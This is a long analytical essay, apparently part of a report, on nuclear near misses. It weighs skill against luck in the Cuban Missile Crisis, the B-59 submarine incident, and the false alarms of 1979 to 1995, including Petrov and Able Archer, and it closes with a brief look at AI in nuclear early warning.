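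The United States and Russia still use a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including launch notifications, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. China has a notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it voluntarily warned Washington of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China and the United States met once for arms control talks, in November 2023, but the talks lapsed when Beijing objected to American arms sales to Taiwan. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at Shenzhen. It would not limit warheads, but the record of the hotline suggests it might be useful in a confrontation over Taiwan.

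## Was the Cuban Missile Crisis settled by skill or by luck?

The United States and the Soviet Union had no hotline and hardly any arms control agreements in October 1962, so treaties cannot explain how they got through the Cuban missile crisis. For about twenty-five years, most Americans thought President Kennedy's nerve explained it. *In Time of Crisis* (Alsop and Bartlett, 1962) published the best-known line of that story, Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked."

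Both governments have since released tapes, cables and military records, and surviving officials have met to compare what they knew at the time. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, now look more cautious than they did in 1962. But historians have found many dangerous events that neither man ordered.

### Thirteen days

In the summer of 1962, Khrushchev began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, where the United States had sponsored a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Sherwin describes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* how national security adviser McGeorge Bundy brought the news to Kennedy's bedroom two days later. Kennedy assembled a group of advisers known as the ExComm, and they debated in secret for six days.

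On 22 October, Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He warned that he would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, but work on the missile sites continued, and more than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion.

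Khrushchev offered privately on 26 October to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A few hours later, news reached Washington that a Soviet crew had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, promised the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles in Turkey too, provided Moscow kept this secret. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he was withdrawing his missiles.

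### The case for skill

Twenty years after the crisis, six of Kennedy's advisers, including Rusk, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, defended his handling of it in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They called the settlement fundamentally the achievement of Kennedy and Khrushchev and praised Kennedy for taking his time. Robert Kennedy likewise wrote in his memoir that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far greater risks" (quoted in Hatfield, 2013, *Luck in war*).

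Many advisers at first preferred an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have missed some of the missiles. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, was among its strongest supporters. When asked what would follow, he predicted that Moscow would destroy the American missiles in Turkey and that Washington would then have to attack a base inside the Soviet Union. He hoped cooler heads would prevail after that. The blockade put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone, and Kennedy could still order an attack if it failed.

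Kennedy also showed restraint after the Soviet crew shot down the U-2. The ExComm had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb the site responsible if this happened, but he decided to wait. According to a press report reproduced by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed that Moscow had escalated on purpose. They were wrong. Kennedy didn't know whether Moscow had ordered the attack, but he deserves credit for waiting because it was the right decision either way.

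The trade over Turkey gave Khrushchev something in return for his retreat. Kennedy had also prepared a fallback, which Rusk revealed in 1987. If the private offer failed, a former United Nations official would suggest that the UN secretary-general publicly propose the trade, which Kennedy could then accept. Historians disagree about whether he would have accepted it.

Khrushchev deserves much of the credit as well. Katzenstein writes that he flew into a rage when he learned of the coming blockade and shouted contradictory orders. But the journalist Michael Dobbs later showed that Khrushchev had ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back before the blockade took effect. They were hundreds of miles away when Rusk made his remark about blinking. He then accepted a settlement that made him look like the loser, because the American concession on Turkey stayed secret.

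A false report influenced Khrushchev's final decision. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali recount that Soviet leaders heard on 28 October that Kennedy was about to speak on television again. They feared he would announce an attack, so they rushed their answer onto the radio, but Kennedy had no such speech planned. Khrushchev had already told his colleagues that they would have to retreat, so the report probably affected the speed of the settlement more than its content.

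### The mistakes that came first

The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, is much less impressed by the American side. He accuses Kennedy's admirers of writing false history because they praised Kennedy for refusing a trade he had made. Only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the trade. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not, and Bernstein wonders whether knowing would have made him more willing to negotiate over Vietnam as president.

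Bernstein also finds the ExComm's discussions poor. Its members hardly considered that Khrushchev might be trying to protect Cuba, respond to the missiles in Turkey, or catch up in the arms race. Yet some of them knew that the CIA had been carrying out secret attacks on Cuba for a year. Kennedy wanted more sabotage in Cuba on 16 October, the day he learned of the Soviet missiles there. Soviet or Cuban forces could have mistaken that sabotage for the start of an invasion.

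Kennedy and his advisers also rejected private diplomacy almost without discussion. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy on 18 October to approach Khrushchev in secret. If that failed, Kennedy could still order a blockade, whereas a public confrontation would be hard to undo. Bohlen's advice was sensible but also risky. Khrushchev could have stalled until the missiles were ready to fire, or announced them himself and made it harder for Kennedy to demand their removal.

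Khrushchev's planning was worse. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published Soviet military documents that Russia had declassified in 2022. It quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who used the documents to argue that the missile deployment was a badly planned gamble that needed "improbably good luck" to succeed. Kennedy and Khrushchev showed more skill in ending the crisis than in starting it.

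### Did American superiority make the outcome safe?

On another view, the crisis was never very dangerous because the Soviet Union was bound to lose a nuclear war. Katzenstein puts the American lead in nuclear weapons at 17 to 1. Bernstein estimates that the United States could have fired about 3,000 weapons in a first salvo, and the Soviet Union about 250. The Soviet Union probably had only 20 to 44 intercontinental missiles, compared with about 177 American ones.

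The crisis is the best historical case for Kroenig's argument that the side with the larger arsenal can take greater risks. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the nuclear imbalance affected Soviet behaviour even though American officials rarely discussed it. Acheson thought Kennedy should have used his advantage. He complained, in a remark quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the United States had a thumbscrew on Khrushchev and should have "given it another turn every day".

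But nuclear superiority would not have protected American cities. If an American first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of the 250 Soviet weapons, 25 would have remained. British and French experts had calculated in the 1950s that ten to fifteen thermonuclear weapons would make normal life in their own countries impossible. The United States is much larger, but no president could have considered 25 tolerable. Six of Kennedy's advisers wrote in Time that superiority was "not in our view a critical factor", and that none of them had looked to it for comfort.

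American superiority also helps explain why the crisis began. Khrushchev had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and putting some in Cuba was a quick way to threaten the United States. Katzenstein adds that if the American lead had worked as the theory suggests, it should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and made Kennedy bolder once they arrived.

The advisers gave more weight to American conventional strength near Cuba. That strength probably made Khrushchev more willing to retreat, because he could not have defended the island for long without nuclear weapons. But the advisers relied on a bad estimate of what an invasion would face.

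### What neither leader controlled

American planners believed that about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. McNamara learned at a conference in Havana in 1992 that there had been about 40,000, and that they had tactical nuclear weapons, including warheads for short-range Luna rockets that could have destroyed an invasion force on the beaches. Katzenstein writes that McNamara had to grip the table to steady himself. McNamara told the conference that an invasion would almost certainly have led to nuclear war.

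That judgement depends on who could have ordered the rockets fired. According to Hatfield, General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had authority to use tactical nuclear missiles if American troops landed. Katzenstein says the decision was Pliyev's rather than Moscow's for several days. But on 27 October Moscow told him not to use any nuclear weapon without its approval. The warheads had no electronic locks, so the order depended on every officer near them obeying it under attack. This would have mattered only if Kennedy ordered an invasion. His military chiefs recommended one, but he was plainly looking for reasons to avoid it.

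Soviet officers in Cuba acted on their own when they shot down the U-2. Pliyev had forbidden them to fire without his permission unless they were under attack, and he was away from his headquarters. Two generals had only minutes to decide whether the aircraft was part of an attack, and they gave the order themselves. Kennedy's skill stopped this accident from growing. If he had kept to the ExComm's plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers within a day or so.

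On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. It had been flying near the North Pole to collect samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and there the northern lights dazzled the pilot and his compass was of little use. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American F-102 fighters went up to protect it. The F-102s carried nuclear missiles, which was routine at a raised level of alert, but the chiefs who ordered them into the air did not know this. The U-2 got home without the two groups of fighters meeting.

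This was a serious near miss, because Soviet commanders could have mistaken the plane for a final scouting flight before an attack. Khrushchev gave Kennedy a similar warning in his letter of 28 October, saying that Soviet forces might easily mistake such a plane for a nuclear bomber. Neither leader helped bring the plane home safely.

Two American false alarms that month were probably less dangerous than they sound. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. This set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, signaling that war had begun. Pilots there started their nuclear-armed interceptors and headed for take-off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

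The Wisconsin pilots believed they were at war and might have fired on an American aircraft by mistake. But their planes were built to shoot down bombers, and there were no Soviet bombers near Wisconsin, so a war with the Soviet Union would have taken several more mistakes.

On 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape that simulated such an attack, and at that moment a satellite came over the horizon and confused the operators. The office that normally warned them about satellites had moved to other work because of the crisis.

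Kennedy had promised a full retaliatory response to this kind of attack. But the report was of a single missile due to land within minutes, so nobody could have organised a retaliatory strike before finding out that Tampa had not been hit. The alarm would have been much more dangerous if it had shown many missiles, or if the United States had planned to launch on warning.

Other dangers came from ordinary military routine. Bernstein mentions that the American command announced a very high state of alert over open radio, and that the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from California. Soviet observers could have read either as preparation for a first strike. He points out that neither Kennedy nor a senior adviser was in control in any of the American cases.

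### What happened on submarine B-59?

The most famous near miss of the crisis involves the Soviet submarine B-59 and Vasily Arkhipov, whom many popular accounts call the man who saved the world. The evidence for this incident is weaker than for most of the other events, and the people who were there disagree about what happened.

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Russian Arctic for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records. The captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack made a hole in the hull. The US Navy did not know the torpedoes existed.

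American ships and aircraft tracked B-59 on 27 October and tried to make it surface by dropping practice depth charges, which make a loud bang but do little harm. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, later said that his crew also dropped hand grenades packed in toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode near the hull. Washington had told the Soviet foreign ministry what the signals meant, but the submarine commanders said the message never reached them. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, states that B-59 received it. The commanders' version seems more likely because they were in a position to know, although they had a motive to make the Americans look reckless.

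Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio interception team, gave the best-known account of what happened inside. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees and officers fainting from bad air. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it, shouting that the war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans and die. Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

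Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, gave a different account at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022) published it in English as his only known public statement on the matter. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells close by. Savitsky came up to the bridge and was too blinded and shocked to give orders. Arkhipov said the captain "could have" instinctively ordered a dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the planes had really been attacking. He did not say that Savitsky gave the order, or mention his own part.

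Arkhipov was the only man at the conference who had been on the bridge, so his account deserves weight. But he had come to defend the navy, and he was angry that a journalist had published Orlov's story. He may have been vague to protect Savitsky, who had died, or because less happened than Orlov claimed.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky did order the crew to make an urgent dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to Ketov, a signals officer blocking the narrow stairway with his equipment delayed Savitsky on his way down. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not aboard, so he was repeating what others had told him.

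Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator, remembered that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind. Peace News, following the historian Serhii Plokhy, adds Leonenko's story of a second order, given on the surface. In this version, the crew had begun to prepare the torpedo, which contradicts Ketov's account, when the destroyer *Cony* flashed an apology for the aircraft's behaviour and Arkhipov read it just in time. *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book, says that "if Plokhy's account can be believed", an American captain's courtesy and a Soviet sailor's clumsiness saved the planet.

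The written records cannot settle the question. Deck logs from the *Beale* and the *Cony* confirm the pursuit, the practice charges and the time B-59 surfaced, but nobody on those ships could hear what Savitsky said. The Soviet commanders drafted a report in December 1962 that does not mention an incident on B-59. There may have been no incident, or the commanders may have been hiding it from their superiors, as the Archive believes.

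The records and witnesses establish that Savitsky, the exhausted captain of B-59, had a nuclear torpedo and was being harassed in a way he could easily have taken for an attack. He probably ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, since three men who served on the submarine said so. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they spoke decades later, after some of the story was public. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* notes that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. The National Security Archive writes that he called for the torpedo's launch, and The American Scholar describes a command to fire it, but Orlov and Ketov mention only an order to prepare it.

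It is also uncertain how many officers had to agree before Savitsky could fire the torpedo. Many accounts say he needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. According to the Archive, the spoken instructions to the captains concerned damage to the hull, and B-59's hull was intact. A captain who thought a war had started might have ignored these limits.

Whether skill or luck deserves more credit depends on which witness is right. If Orlov is right, Savitsky regained control of himself after talking to two colleagues, which was skill, helped by design if the rules required their consent. If Ketov or Leonenko is right, a good deal depended on a man being stuck in a stairway, which was clearly luck. In either version, it was also lucky that Arkhipov was aboard, because as the brigade's chief of staff he could have sailed on any of the four submarines.

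### Would a torpedo have started a general war?

A nuclear torpedo would probably have sunk at least one American warship and killed hundreds of sailors, but it would not have started a general war by itself. Kennedy would still have had to decide what to do, as Pauly and McDermott imply when they describe the brink as a series of ledges. His warning of 22 October was about missiles fired from Cuba and did not commit him to attack the Soviet Union over a ship lost at sea.

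If a Soviet submarine captain had fired a nuclear weapon without orders, Kennedy would have been under enormous pressure to act. A Soviet crew had just shot down a U-2, and his military chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba and then invade. It would have been very hard to persuade them that the captain had no orders to fire. Khrushchev would not have known what had happened either, and he might have expected an American attack at any moment.

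If the Soviet submarine B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, the most likely result would have been an American attack on Cuba, where Soviet troops had their own nuclear weapons. The two sides could then have reached general war in a few steps, each easier to take than the last. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had been trying all day to find a way out, and a nuclear explosion in the open ocean might have frightened them into an immediate ceasefire. If the reported order was real, the B-59 incident was a near miss for nuclear use, and it could plausibly have led to general war.

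### The participants change their minds

McNamara signed the 1982 essay that credited Kennedy and Khrushchev with the outcome. Later, after learning about the tactical weapons in Cuba and many of the near misses, he said that both sides had "absolutely lucked out". Bernstein reports that these revelations led McNamara to conclude that nobody can manage such crises and that leaders must avoid them. His later verdict deserves more weight because he knew more when he gave it.

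Acheson's phrase "plain dumb luck" is weaker evidence. He had wanted an air strike, and Kennedy's success without one suggested that his advice was wrong, which gave him an obvious reason to call Kennedy lucky. Papers Past's *Kennedy was out of his depth*, a 1971 newspaper report, quotes Acheson as saying that Kennedy was not decisive. Acheson thought Kennedy had used too little force and was lucky to get away with it, while McNamara thought the force they did use could have killed everyone.

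### Compromise and dread

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein gave a different account of the skill involved. They argued that threats had helped cause the crisis. American officials had boasted of their nuclear lead and threatened Cuba, and Khrushchev responded by placing missiles there. In their view, the crisis ended because each leader learned what the other needed. Khrushchev wanted Cuba safe, Kennedy needed the missiles gone, and each came to believe that the other was also afraid of war. The two leaders then made concessions that neither would have made in a contest of resolve.

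The secret trade and the exchange of letters fit this account well. But Khrushchev might not have compromised without the blockade and the troops in Florida, so pressure probably mattered more than Lebow and Stein suggest. They also relied partly on interviews conducted some twenty-five years later with Soviet officials, who then had good reason to describe their side as peaceful.

The psychologist James Blight put fear at the centre of his account of the crisis. According to Katzenstein, he used the secret tapes and interviews to reconstruct how the crisis felt to people who did not know how it would end. At the start they thought about how much risk to take. By the last weekend McNamara and others felt they were sliding into a war they might be unable to stop. McNamara answered "It was not a game and there were no chickens" when an interviewer described the crisis as a game of chicken that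 Khrushchev had lost.

Katzenstein thinks this shared dread led Kennedy and Khrushchev to cooperate. He adds that power was spread across thousands of people and machines, so even a wise president could control only part of what happened. He quotes the political theorist Jairus Grove, who thinks Kennedy was "more like a mascot than a quarterback". That understates Kennedy's role. He could not steer a lost U-2, but he decided that the United States would not bomb Cuba on 27 October, and that decision probably mattered more than any other that day.

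### Did the danger make the leaders careful?

If Blight is right, it is harder to divide the credit between skill and luck. The leaders were careful because they feared losing control, and they feared this partly because accidents kept happening. The loss of the U-2 over Cuba could have started a war, but it also gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to settle that night. Their mutual fear was a form of what this report calls unplanned restraint, and it led them to act skillfully.

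Theodore Voorhees took this reasoning furthest. In *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), he argued that both leaders were so determined to avoid nuclear war that there was never much danger of one. Both did act with that determination in the last days of the crisis. Kennedy's six advisers also came to think that both men would have done everything possible to prevent escalation, but added that at the time, nobody near the top of either government could be sure the other side would.

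Fear also restrains only people who feel it. Fidel Castro faced a more immediate danger than Kennedy or Khrushchev, yet he wrote to Khrushchev on the night of 26 October urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. The Joint Chiefs recommended attacking Cuba. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, studied French records of the crisis and disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. On B-59, if the witnesses are right, Savitsky moved to prepare his torpedo because he believed war had begun.

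It mattered who was in charge. Hatfield points out that Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how governments blundered into the First World War, and he counts Kennedy's convictions as a kind of luck. But if a person's own character counted as luck, nobody could ever show skill. Kennedy's restraint was skill, though everyone else was lucky that he was president, since he had won the election by only about 0.2 per cent of the vote.

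Kennedy and Khrushchev's fear could not directly prevent accidents they were unaware of. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, or that nuclear warheads for the Luna rockets were already in Cuba, and Khrushchev could not reach B-59 while it was submerged. The two leaders' caution shortened the crisis, which left less time for accidents and so reduced how much luck they needed, but they still needed some.

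The danger continued after the settlement of 28 October because the US Navy kept hunting the Soviet submarines. It tracked B-130 continuously for 14 hours until the submarine surfaced, then pursued B-36 until it also had to surface. Each carried a nuclear torpedo, and the American crews still did not know this.

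## How close did false alarms and the 1983 war scare come to war?

The false alarms of October 1962 came during a real confrontation, but the United States did not then plan to fire its missiles on a warning alone. By the late 1970s, both superpowers had the option to do so. A technical fault could then start a war even when there was no crisis, if enough people believed the false alarm for long enough.

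Historians have reconstructed four later alarms, from 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, in some detail. How close each came to war depends on how far up the chain of command the warning travelled and what else would have had to go wrong before anyone fired a missile.

### The exercise tape

The American procedure had three stages. When sensors detected a possible launch, duty officers at the warning centre and the main command posts conferred by telephone. If they could not dismiss the warning, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and could put bomber crews on alert. The president joined only at the third stage, the missile attack conference.

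On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the Nebraska headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Officers called a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command plane left the ground without him.

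The officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a missile. They called off the alarm after about six minutes. Simulated attack data, prepared for tests and exercises, had got into the live warning system. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure, but it built a separate centre for running tests to keep simulated attacks off the live computers.

A launch would have required several more mistakes. Officers would have had to disregard the sensor stations and call the president, who would have had to order a nuclear attack within minutes. But the three command posts had all shown the same attack because they received the same false data, so an officer in Nebraska who learned that the Pentagon's screens matched his own had no additional evidence of an attack.

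The American response itself could also have caused trouble, because Soviet observers who saw the fighters and the command plane take off might have wondered what the Americans were preparing. When the story leaked, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

### A chip worth 46 cents

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD was supposed to be the source of the warning, but its screens showed nothing. The Nebraska screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. A threat assessment conference met anyway, and an airborne command post took off from Hawaii before officers agreed that the alarm was false.

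NORAD's equipment constantly sent the other command posts a message reporting zero missiles, to confirm that the line was working. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The messages carried no error-detecting codes, although commercial computer networks already used them. The same thing happened three days later, because engineers had left the equipment connected while they looked for the fault. NORAD then added the missing checks.

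One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was about to call Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates placed the story in November 1979, but a call at that hour fits June 1980 better.

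Even if Brzezinski had reached Carter, the president would have heard within minutes that the other sensors were clear. The 1980 alarm was easier to disprove than the one in 1979 because the faulty chip produced numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. If it had sent the same believable number to every screen, the officers would have needed longer to recognize the alarm as false.

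### What Petrov saw

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a satellite warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a screen. The computer had registered a missile rising from a base in the United States and rated the detection highly reliable. Over the next few minutes it registered four more.

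Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The satellite system had entered service only the year before, and Petrov, an engineer who had worked on its operating instructions, knew it had faults. Officers watching the satellite's pictures could not see a rocket flame. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Ground radars found nothing in the minutes that followed. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

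Many popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. When he received an award in New York in 2006, the Russian mission to the United Nations objected that neither country would have launched on data from a single system, and that leaders would have waited for satellites, ground radars and intelligence reports to agree. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying this, but much of the argument does not depend on trusting it.

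If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had to pass the report to the General Staff, which would have had to pass it to the political leadership. Soviet radars could have detected incoming warheads some ten to fifteen minutes before impact, and they would have found none. The leaders could have waited until then at fairly low risk to their forces, because five American land-based missiles carried at most fifteen warheads, far too few to destroy about 1,400 Soviet missiles in silos, let alone the submarines.

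A few warheads could have killed the leadership in Moscow, however, and Soviet planners had reason to fear such an attack. In 1980 President Carter had approved a strategy that included strikes on Soviet leaders, and American officials had deliberately revealed this. Relations were also terrible. On 1 September Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner they mistook for a spy plane, killing everyone aboard. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought the whole Soviet system was geared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly.

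Blair was right about the mood in Moscow, but the Soviets still had radars to check a warning against. If Petrov had mistakenly reported an attack, the most likely result would have been a terrifying quarter of an hour that ended when nothing appeared on the radar screens. The chance of something worse was real, and much higher than in 1979 or 1980, because the leaders were frightened and their newest sensor was wrong. Petrov deserves credit for ending the alarm as the first person who had to judge it. He thought some of his colleagues, who were career soldiers and not engineers, would have passed it on.

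### Yeltsin's briefcase

The Russian alarm of 25 January 1995 went further up the chain of command than any of the others, though it came in a much friendlier period. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and to Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given advance notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the operators.

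Even a single missile could look like the start of an attack, because military planners had long worried that a nuclear strike might begin with one explosion high in the atmosphere to disable radars and communications. The warning went to the General Staff and then to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase that let him confer with his commanders and authorise a launch. After several minutes it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

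Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He may have exaggerated, since his army was fighting a bloody war in Chechnya and he had reasons to look like a vigilant commander. Even if his account is accurate, the alarm seems to have been some distance from war. The rocket's path would soon have shown that it was no threat, and Yeltsin would have had to order a nuclear attack on the United States, with which Russia was on good terms, because of one object on a radar screen, with no second missile following it.

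### The exercise of November 1983

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons, this time using new procedures. It followed an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During the exercise, some aircraft left their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The nuclear phase began on 7 November, a major Soviet holiday, when Soviet planners thought a surprise attack especially likely. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had been in hospital for months. Soviet officers also knew that an exercise could conceal an attack, because they had used one to prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

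The story of a war scare comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He reported that on 8 or 9 November the KGB had sent its stations an urgent but mistaken message that American forces had gone on alert. One possible reason given in the message was that the countdown to a first strike had begun under cover of the exercise.

Western intelligence also noticed unusual Soviet military activity. Air force units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and Soviet forces reportedly dispersed 75 mobile missiles to the field. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence work, completed a secret report based on about 100 interviews. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on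 a hair trigger" without meaning to.

Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to respond with an alert of his own. In 1989 he wrote a memo complaining that the intelligence agencies had never taken the episode seriously enough. The American government released the memo in 2021, along with intelligence suggesting that the commander of a Soviet air army had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

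### The case against a war scare

The historian Simon Miles (2020) rejected this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He found in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries that officials had followed Able Archer calmly. He also found that RYaN, the KGB's project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was nowhere near operational in 1983, though it is said to have fed the panic. The available records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, mention neither the exercise nor a possible surprise attack. Several senior officials, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later denied knowing of any preparations to strike first.

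Miles's critics reply that the archives are incomplete. Some Politburo records remain secret, and important conversations may have taken place at Andropov's bedside, where nobody took minutes. The East German secret police shredded many files in 1989 but kept those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. When interviewed, Akhromeyev could not remember Able Archer, but he remembered two larger exercises that autumn as the most dangerous NATO held. Some officials may therefore have feared the autumn manoeuvres without knowing this one by name, but Akhromeyev said he had never thought war was imminent.

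The two sides are partly arguing about different people. Miles has good evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders were about to order an attack, because a decision of that size should have left some trace in records or memories. The intelligence released the year after his article concerns air force units, and a commander may arm his aircraft as a precaution without believing that war is coming. The danger may still have come from lower-ranking officers who had weapons ready and could have misread an accident or an American move.

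For Able Archer to lead to war, American commanders would probably first have had to answer the Soviet alert with a real alert. Soviet units would then have seen the exercise turn into the preparations they feared. Perroots's advice prevented that first step, but the Advisory Board thought he and his colleagues had acted on instinct rather than informed guidance. They did not know how worried the Soviets might be, so it was fortunate that his sensible decision was also the safe one.

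A spy may also have helped by reassuring Moscow. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters, later said his handlers asked him on 9 November whether NATO was preparing an attack, and that he told them he saw no sign of it. Historians can confirm only part of his story.

It is still uncertain whether Able Archer was a near miss. The Soviet alert seems to have been real, but nobody has shown that anyone with the authority to start a war considered starting one.

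Kalanyos (2026), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, argues that such experiences can make leaders more careful, and uses both Able Archer and Petrov's satellite alarm as cases. President Reagan's response to Able Archer fits this argument. He wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them, and he adopted a milder tone in public two months later. But the satellite alarm could not have taught Reagan anything, because the Soviet Union kept it secret for the rest of the decade.

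### Why one false alarm was never enough

False alarms were common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system in 1980 and found that in eighteen months officers had evaluated 147 false indications as possible threats, and another four had led to threat assessment conferences. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

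Those who credit design have good evidence, because the system caught every one of these errors. A record of 151 false alarms without a launch suggests that the checks worked. The officers of 1979 and 1980 also largely followed their procedures by comparing the warnings with separate sensors.

Separate sensors help guard against false alarms because unrelated faults rarely coincide. Suppose a country's satellites and its radars each produce one serious false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. The two overlap only if the radar alarm starts within ten minutes before or after the satellite alarm. That is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, so a double false alarm should happen about once in 26,000 years.

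The calculation fails if one cause can affect both systems. Suppose a shared fault, such as test data loaded into a common computer, makes both report an attack once a century. Improving the satellites or the radars would then hardly reduce the number of double alarms. The 1979 alarm was partly of this kind, since the false data reached several command posts at once, though luckily it did not reach the sensor stations.

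Human judgment can also be a shared fault. Officers dismissed the American alarms partly because the Soviet Union had no apparent reason to attack at the time. In a crisis, a commander who already expects an attack may believe a weak satellite signal and explain away a radar that shows nothing. A hundred recoveries from false alarms in ordinary weeks are therefore weak evidence of how the same officers would perform in a crisis like that of October 1962.

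The warning systems were robust against isolated technical faults in quiet times, and those recoveries were not a run of luck. The luck was mostly in the timing. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come during a confrontation, and Petrov's came six weeks before Able Archer rather than during it.

### Should software do the doubting?

Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into the work that Petrov and the NORAD officers did. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending this agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each to make its own declaration. But an agreement about launch decisions does not cover reading sensors, sorting intelligence or advising leaders, the earlier stages in which all the false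 alarms described above arose.

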